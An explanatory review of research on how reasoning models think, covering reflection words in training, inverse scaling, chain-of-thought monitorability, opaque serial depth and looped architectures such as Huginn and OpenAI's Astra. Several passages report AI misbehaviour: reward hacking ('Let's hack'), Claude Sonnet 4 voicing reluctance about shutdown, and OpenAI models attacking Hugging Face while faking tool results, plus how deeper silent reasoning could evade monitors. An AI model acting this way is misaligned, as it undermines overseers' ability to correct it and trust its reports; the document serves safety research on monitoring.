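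As its responses grew longer during training, the model began to sound as if it was reconsidering its work. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one solution the model stopped in the middle of its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and went through the problem again. DeepSeek described this behavior as sophisticated reasoning that had developed without instruction.

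Some of the increase may have simpler causes. The ten words include common ones such as "but" and "however", and a longer response will contain more of them even if the model uses them at the same rate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), the number of responses containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" rose in training runs where responses got longer, and fell slightly in one where they got shorter. DeepSeek also doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length at step 8,200, and attributes a jump in length and accuracy to that change. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same time.

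The training method may itself have made the responses longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the method divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in an answer of 1,000, so the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. When they removed this division, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the models performed just as well.

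Writing more does not by itself improve a model's reasoning. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded a model directly for longer responses. It wrote much more, but its accuracy hardly changed.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model DeepSeek had started from. That model already wrote "aha" and "wait" and suggested verifying its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

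*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked for reflection even earlier, during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. The researchers tested 40 snapshots of the open OLMo-2 models on six sets of questions. They gave each snapshot a chain of thought containing an error, added the word "Wait," and checked whether it could still reach the right answer. In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and question set, the model recovered at least once from a planted error. In 154, it recovered at least once from a mistake of its own. A single recovery is weak evidence, and the added "Wait," was close to an instruction to reconsider. But recoveries became more common with more pre-training, so the ability didn't originate in reinforcement learning.

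Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. These are some of their results, with accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Model | Training stage | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 11%, 91% | 0, under 0.01 |
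| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating another model's reasoning | 36%, 90% | Under 0.01, 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Late pre-training | 0.1%, 36% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reinforcement learning | 52%, 85% | 5.07, 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught to write "wait" | Reinforcement learning | 41%, 78% | 7.52, 0 |

The first model's gain looks larger than it was, because the prompt format didn't suit its base model. Still, in 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started without the word "wait", it remained rarer than one in 20,000 tokens, while accuracy rose by a median of 43 percentage points. The word usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, it appeared at a training stage where the developers had added examples of written reasoning.

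Reinforcement learning multiplied the use of the word in some models that already used it, but eliminated it in the run shown in the last row of the table. Responses in that run also shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767, although accuracy nearly doubled. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while writing less and showing less reflection.

A model can also reconsider a step without writing "wait", but Kou and colleagues found that similar phrases, such as "hold on", didn't replace it. When models do write "wait", it is some evidence of an error. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote it soon after 74% of passages with a planted arithmetic error, up from 47%, and 25% of passages without one, up from 20%. The training made the model better at noticing errors, but also slightly more likely to doubt correct work. All the reinforcement learning runs used models with at most 32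 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

Reinforcement learning also seems to work better on models that already reflect on their reasoning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two small models learning an arithmetic game. Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack and set subgoals, while Llama didn't, and Qwen improved far more. When the researchers first trained Llama on text rich in these behaviours, it then improved about as much as Qwen.

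### New abilities or better odds?

If models can already reflect before reinforcement learning, perhaps they can also already solve the problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt will almost always fail on its first try, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries.

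The models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26% to 43%, but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

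Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes some solutions the model could already produce more likely, and others so unlikely that the model no longer finds them. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

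*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports part of this conclusion. The researchers had a base model write the text and steered its internal activity towards particular kinds of reasoning at moments chosen with the help of a reasoning model. Steering 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered roughly 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, but much less of the improvement from training by imitation.

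Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could let a model solve problems that its base model can't. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, reported that it could. After more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that its base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model was weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on problems that get harder in stages. Training in stages also extended the range of problems that Huang and colleagues' small transformers could solve.

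For long chains of reasoning, the difference between gaining a new ability and getting better odds of success partly disappears. Suppose a task has three difficult steps, and the base model gets each one right once in 1,000 attempts. It would complete the task about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If training raises the success rate to 40% per step, the model completes the task about 6% of the time. The base model could already do each step occasionally, but in practice only the trained model can do the whole task.

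### When more reasoning leads models astray

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2025 on tasks designed so that extra reasoning might hurt performance. They first varied the length of reasoning by asking for more or less of it in the prompt, which changes little besides length. They also had each model answer the same question five times without any instruction about length, then compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because a model may write more when it is already confused.

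In the simplest task, a model must count the fruits in a question that mentions, for example, an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant statistics or computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it didn't reason. When the prompt asked for long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further when a question contained five distractions, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. But this happened only when the prompt didn't set the length of R1's reasoning, so confusion probably caused the long answers.

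The models went wrong in different ways. The Claude models tended to take up an irrelevant detail, consider the simple answer, and then return to the detail. OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractions, but questions that resembled famous puzzles misled it. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but o3 often tried to use the solution to the well-known birthday problem. It did better when more distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

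In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor. The longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less its predictions followed study time and the more they followed sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted little. Giving the model examples of students with known grades largely fixed this.

The last of the main tasks used logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines who has which job, house and so on. The models' longer answers were generally less accurate than their shorter ones. In the longest answers, the models tested every possibility and questioned sound deductions. However, when the prompt set the amount of reasoning, accuracy did not consistently decline with length, so again the length may have been a symptom, not a cause, of the models' difficulty. Gema and colleagues also found no harm from longer reasoning on several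 standard arithmetic tests.

It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still make these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra mostly scores higher on Artificial Analysis's index when it reasons for longer, but the models of 2025 also did well on ordinary tests, so its scores are weak evidence of how it handles questions designed to mislead.

The effect of longer reasoning depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio question-answering model whose accuracy fell sharply as it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, its accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 77%. The best chains were only 35 to 40 tokens long, so this is weak evidence about chains of thousands of tokens.

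### Answers about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions related to AI safety. A typical question in one set was whether the model is okay with being unplugged now that its developers have built a better assistant. When they prompted the models to reason more, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

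The content of Sonnet 4's reasoning also changed. Without reasoning, the model usually denied having any wish to continue. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, it often said it was reluctant to be shut down but doubted whether the feeling was genuine.

This is one of the few cases in which something like a new attitude appears as a single model reasons for longer, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning makes models want to survive. Only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent trend in that direction. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend for any model, and with so many comparisons a few trends could arise by chance. The test also measures only which answer a model chooses, and a model that chooses the answer against being unplugged may do nothing to prevent it.

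### Consistent and erratic errors

A model that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction on each attempt, while a model that fails to pursue any goal consistently should make different errors on different attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure which kind of error becomes more common as models reason for longer.

They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

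error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model writes a program that must pass a single test, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A model that passes 90% of the time has an average squared error of 0.10. Its average score is 0.1 below the target, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, which makes its incoherence 90%. A model that always fails has an incoherence of zero.

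Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. They examined length in several ways, with different results:

| Comparison | What differs besides length | Incoherence when reasoning is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw short or long chains | The difficulty of the questions | Higher |
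| Shorter and longer attempts at the same task | Whatever made the model write more | Higher |
| Smaller and larger reasoning budgets | Only the setting | Slightly lower, except for Sonnet 4 |

Harder questions could explain the first result. The second is more informative, since the shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate, but the model may still have reasoned for longer because it was unsure. The researchers changed the reasoning length themselves only in the third comparison, where the effect was small and mostly in the opposite direction. They suggest that larger reasoning budgets let models correct more of their errors. Long reasoning often accompanies erratic errors, but there is little evidence that it causes them.

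Larger models weren't consistently more or less erratic. As Qwen3 models grew, their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger transformers made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

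Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the results don't justify such predictions, and that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is misleadingly different from the ordinary one. The programming example supports the second objection, since most people wouldn't call a model that passes 90% of the time incoherent, or one that always fails coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that sorting questions by how much reasoning models use on them leaves the main conclusion open to other explanations. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that the single number combines at least three different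 problems.

The consistency of a model's errors also doesn't establish whether it has an unwanted goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias but needn't have any unwanted goal, while a burglar who tries a different window each night has varied behaviour and a constant aim. Most of the tasks tested whether the model could give a correct answer, so they couldn't show whether it would pursue some other aim over a long run. The researchers warn that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

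A model can succeed at increasingly long tasks while its remaining failures become less predictable. A reader's comment on *anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* cites METR's time horizons as evidence that models are getting better at staying on course. Those horizons have grown from minutes to about a working week, which would be impossible if long runs inevitably became erratic. But they measure success, while the "hot mess" results describe the failures that remain.

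### Keeping to instructions under attack

Longer reasoning can also make a model harder to manipulate. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied attempts to make OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini act against their instructions. The researchers let the same models spend more computation on reasoning, without training them to resist these attacks. More reasoning lowered the success rate of a variety of attacks, in many cases to nearly zero, but there were important exceptions where it didn't help.

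This experiment changes little besides the length of the reasoning, so it is better evidence about length than a comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including Qwen3, when they controlled the length of the reasoning. But if attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to manipulate.

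Training also affects how much a model gains from extra reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning gives the most protection to models that are already robust, because they can recognise and follow the relevant instructions even under attack. When the researchers weakened the attacks so that the inputs looked more like the training data, less robust models also benefited from extra reasoning.

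## What changes if the steps happen inside the network and are not written down?

Researchers learned of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment", and of Claude Sonnet 4's doubts about its own reluctance to be shut down, by reading what the models wrote. A model that took the same steps inside the network might reach the same answers, but nobody could follow its reasoning by reading it.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

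In a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this fact. About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It argues that the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside servers, probably take a lot of planning. A plan with many more dependent steps than the network has layers can't fit into one forward pass, so the model has to keep some intermediate results in its chain of thought. People can usually understand those results because models learn to use words from human writing. A monitor, a program that reads the chain and flags suspicious passages, therefore has a chance of catching the plan.

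Models also write down reasoning they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Such remarks help a monitor, but their absence proves little, because the model could have left them out.

Even when a task requires writing, the text may leave out the reasoning that matters. A model may need 5,000 tokens to write a program but only one forward pass to decide to put a flaw in it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while incriminating reasoning stays hidden, and that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning at all. Training can also make the text less informative. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is legible, and rewarding chains that look good may teach a model to leave out its real reasons. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn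 to do more in a single pass.

### Measuring the longest unwritten stretch

The argument depends on how much a model can compute between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this opaque serial depth. To define it, they draw the model's computation as a circuit and mark the points where a person could understand what passes through, such as the written tokens. The depth is the length of the longest path that avoids the marked points. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function, so that a computation with a parallel shortcut doesn't count as deep. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds.

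A small example shows how much the network's design matters. Suppose a model has three layers, A, B and C, and processes five tokens. Let B2 stand for the work of layer B at token 2.

| Design | Longest path that avoids text | Layers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A1 → B2 → C5 | 3 |
| Recurrent network, in which each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token | A1 → A2 → A3 → A4 → A5 → B5 → C5 | 7 |
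| Model that feeds its last internal state back into its first layer | A1 → B1 → C1 → A2 → B2 → C2 → … → C5 | 15 |

In the standard transformer, every move to a later token also goes up a layer, so the number of layers limits the path's length, however long the text is. With 1,000 tokens instead of five, its longest path would still be 3, while the others would grow to 1,002 and 3,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth of a standard transformer grows no faster than L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the length of the model's internal lists of numbers. For a recurrent network, the bound is (L + T) log D. For a model that feeds internal states back instead of writing, as Meta's experimental 2024 method Coconut does, the bound is the standard transformer's multiplied by the number of steps. If a model can store internal states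 in a permanent memory and build on them in later conversations, L, T and D do not limit its depth.

The bound on depth for recurrent networks can be far too high. Mamba, a recurrent design, updates its state in a way that lets a computer combine the updates in pairs, just as monthly changes to a bank balance can be added in pairs. Its depth is therefore only moderately greater than a transformer's, even though it normally runs one token at a time.

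Gemma 3 27B has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest version Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined. But its bound of 11,662 operations is only 2.6 times the smaller model's 4,490, because much of the growth is in width.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also examined a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, side by side and use only a few of them for each token. Their automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a design that uses 11 billion parameters per token, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but they chose the design themselves and gave it only 28 layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculator to Gemma 4 and reports a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts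 version and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version. So the number and make-up of the layers seem to affect depth more than whether they contain experts.

### What counts as readable?

All these figures depend on which points we mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether an overseer could use what passes through a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and whether training pushed that content to resemble human text. Both tests involve judgment, and the question-answering test can only be run on a finished model.

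In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research proposed a rule for deciding which points in a model's computation count as text. The rule, set out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, can be applied before training starts. A point counts as text if the model first learned to produce ordinary text, code or images there, and if the developers have not since added new symbols or continuous values to what can pass through it or retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as text, because nobody can predict before training whether a chain will stay legible. A low opaque serial depth therefore shows only that the model must write during long reasoning, not that anyone will understand what it writes.

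For a standard transformer, their measure comes to about

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the text. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and about a million tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 20 + 17), or 7,120. If the same model fed its internal state back 1,000 times instead of writing, its depth would be about 7 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. (These numbers use slightly different basic operations from Brown-Cohen's, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.)

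The measure has a known flaw. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of small calculations that take many steps but do very little work, which the authors don't consider a real concern.

### DiffusionGemma's rough drafts

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much can hang on the definition. It fills a "canvas" of 256 tokens with random words and revises all of them together in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the provisional text and, for every position, a list of numbers that blends the words it is considering. If we count the blends as unreadable, Engels and colleagues put the opaque serial depth at up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If we count them as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.)

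To find out which count is fairer, the researchers removed every word with a probability of 3% or less from the blends. The model did just as well on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so it wasn't relying on the words they removed. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the remaining words were the same as, or similar to, words that ended up at or near that position. The blends seem to consist mostly of guesses about the final text.

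Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma's output as with Gemma 4's. That result is only partly reassuring, because the model writes long answers as several canvases, one after another, so ordinary text still connected the parts of its reasoning.

Some steps disappeared from the finished text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms and then replaced it. In those cases the 3 is missing from the answer, but it would appear in a log of the rounds.

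DiffusionGemma still has a high depth under Redwood's rule, because the blends were never text. For this model, the experiment is better evidence than the rule. But Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make the blends much harder to read. A developer choosing a design also can't run the experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What extra loops buy

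A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers forms the loop, and two more turn the result into a token. With 32 loops, these eight layers give a depth of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. On each pass, the block receives the original input and its own last state. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32.

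These are Huginn's scores on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing would give 25%:

| Loops | ARC, easier questions | ARC, harder questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 24% | 47% |
| 4 | 57% | 23% | 85% |
| 8 | 66% | 33% | 92% |
| 16 | 68% | 34% | 94% |
| 32 | 70% | 38% | 94% |

Most of the gain came from the first eight loops, and on SciQ, which mainly tests recall, the last doubling added nothing. The number of useful loops also depended on the prompt. Under slightly different scoring, accuracy on the harder ARC questions levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, about 20 when it included one solved example, and 32 when it included 25 to 50 examples.

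Extra loops helped more on harder reasoning. On school word problems, where Huginn wrote out its working, it scored zero with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Partway through training, the looped version solved about 10% of these problems, while a version without loops trained on the same text solved about 2%. But the looped version used far more computation for each token. In its full training run, Huginn used nearly as much computation as a standard model with 32 billion parameters, so its results show that loops can improve a small network, but not that they use computation more efficiently.

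*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on the word problems without written working and varied the number of loops. At every setting, Huginn did much worse than it did with a written chain. Each loop also lengthens the wait by one full pass through the block, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), and standard software stores a separate set of data for every loop.

### When stored states make the chain deeper

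One way to use less of that memory can greatly increase the depth. A transformer stores data about each token it processes and reads that data through attention when it processes later tokens. Normally, the first loop for a new token reads what the first loop stored for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues instead tried a fixed number of storage slots, so later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored.

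If there are ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. In its first loop, the next token therefore reads a result that has already been through five loops, and it can put that result through another five before passing it on. A chain of 1,000 tokens could carry a calculation through about 5,000 loops, although no token goes through more than ten, and the written words could be about something unrelated to the calculation.

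The argument that long reasoning must pass through text fails for a model whose loops share storage, even if the number of loops per token is limited. Huginn did as well on a conversation test when its loops shared only four slots as when each loop had its own storage. However, the researchers introduced the sharing after training, so there is no evidence that Huginn learned to use the long path that sharing creates.

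### Loops and written steps in the same number of rounds

A written chain simulates a circuit one gate at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that a wide enough looped model can evaluate all the gates at the same level in one loop, and that Coconut's internal steps can do the same. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20, that means roughly 20 loops instead of a million tokens. The network has to be wide enough to hold all those values at once.

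For an input of length n, (log n)ᵏ loops give a model the power of majority-gate circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ. The same number of written tokens gives it at most depth (log n)ᵏ⁻¹, because a constant-depth circuit can try every possible text of about log n tokens in parallel. When n is a million, ignoring constant factors, 400 loops reach a depth of 400, while 400 tokens reach a depth of at most 20. Whether the extra depth lets the model solve more problems depends on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. If the number of loops or tokens can grow as any polynomial in n, both methods can do any polynomial-time computation, so the advantage of looping is speed.

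Xu and Sato's experiments with small transformers mostly fit the theory. A transformer could combine a list of 64 shuffles with six loops, while one that wrote out its steps failed with 16 tokens and succeeded with 32. On arithmetic expressions, accuracy was 99% with four loops and 83% with 64 written tokens. Writing out the steps worked better for counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, with 95% accuracy using 64 tokens compared with 91% using eight loops.

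They also prove that writing steps down has an advantage, which comes from randomness. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a chain of thought can estimate a quantity by random sampling. They assume that loops involve no random choices, and that some quantities are easy to estimate with randomness but not without it. Many theorists doubt the second assumption because they expect that efficient algorithms can always do without randomness. The first might not hold either, since a looped model could perhaps take random numbers as an input. This advantage is therefore less secure than the one for loops.

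### What is known about Astra

Looping came to wide attention at the start of September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used a looped design. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post written the next day, describes the design as similar to Huginn's.

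OpenAI has confirmed much less than that. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation in its leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would indirectly admit that Astra has loops, but the Redwood researchers treat the looped design as suggested only by press reports. OpenAI has not published the number of loops, and the blog post's guess of three or four is inferred from Pachocki's statement about depth. That statement doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole response, which would make an enormous difference if Astra shares stored states between loops.

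Astra did improve sharply at reasoning without text. Its time horizon in AISI's mathematics test was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an informal test of chained calculations, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, Astra without written reasoning managed chains about four times as long as Sol's. They were about three times as long when the test used operations that rule out the most obvious statistical tricks.

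A modest increase in depth might explain this. The blog post cites an estimate, from experiments with open models, that the time horizon without written reasoning doubles when a model has 1.3 times as many layers. By that rule, an eightfold rise would take about 2.2 times as many layers. The Redwood researchers independently think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. But the experiments had several confounding factors, repeated layers may add less than new ones, and better training could have produced some or all of the jump.

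### Worried and reassuring readings

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. A looped model may need to write less because it computes more before each token, but so may a larger standard model. On this view, a 32-layer network that loops twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer network that doesn't loop. That seems right for a given depth and without shared storage.

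The worry is that loops make depth much easier to increase. A developer who wants a deeper standard model has to train a new one, but Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and then ran with 64. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, noted that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. All three had signed the 2025 paper on monitoring.

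So far, larger looped models have used fewer loops. According to an AI-written literature summary in the blog post, Ouro uses four loops and Loopie, the largest model, uses two. This suggests that using many loops isn't worthwhile at present, though nobody outside the leading companies knows whether that is true of their models.

Experts also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger of Anthropic once proposed counting a model as reliant on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without it. He counts about 400 in a GPT-3 forward pass, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of AISI objects that a limit in the hundreds is not a real limit, and reports that specialists in circuit complexity agree. Their view fits the theory of parallel computation, in which 20 rounds are enough to combine a million shuffles. Joey Yudelson's rough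 calculation, also cited in the post, suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in one test.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, which shows why monitoring matters in practice. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, thinks reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. During the attack, the models faked the results of software tools. The blog post's author fears that a model could hide such a trick with less silent reasoning than it would need to plan a whole escape, and could then use the faked results to conceal further reasoning.

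Overseers might be able to read the model's state after each loop. Huginn trained with random numbers of loops, so its last layers had to learn to turn the state after almost any loop into a token. In an informal experiment with Ouro, the most likely token was the same after every loop in more than 95% of cases, which would let a monitor concentrate on the few cases where it changed. But a token shows what the model would write at that point, not why. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decoded Huginn's loops during arithmetic and found little sign of an orderly series of intermediate results. Either Huginn wasn't reasoning in such steps or the method couldn't detect them.

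*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* cites OpenAI's own tests, which found Astra's chain of thought substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. The paper describes greater depth as a possible but unestablished cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder, for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

### Proposals for disclosure

Outsiders can't settle most of these questions without information from the companies. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), developers would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including models they use only internally. A company could give the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal little about its own model's design. Outside evaluators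 could check the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims.

Depth alone would not reveal whether a company could later increase a model's hidden reasoning. Redwood Research therefore also wants companies to publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, including the evidence they would require before using one. Companies would test whether their models can learn to evade monitors, and outside experts would review the results. The proposal also covers communication between agents, because agents that exchange internal states instead of text could hide a great deal from an overseer while adding very little depth.
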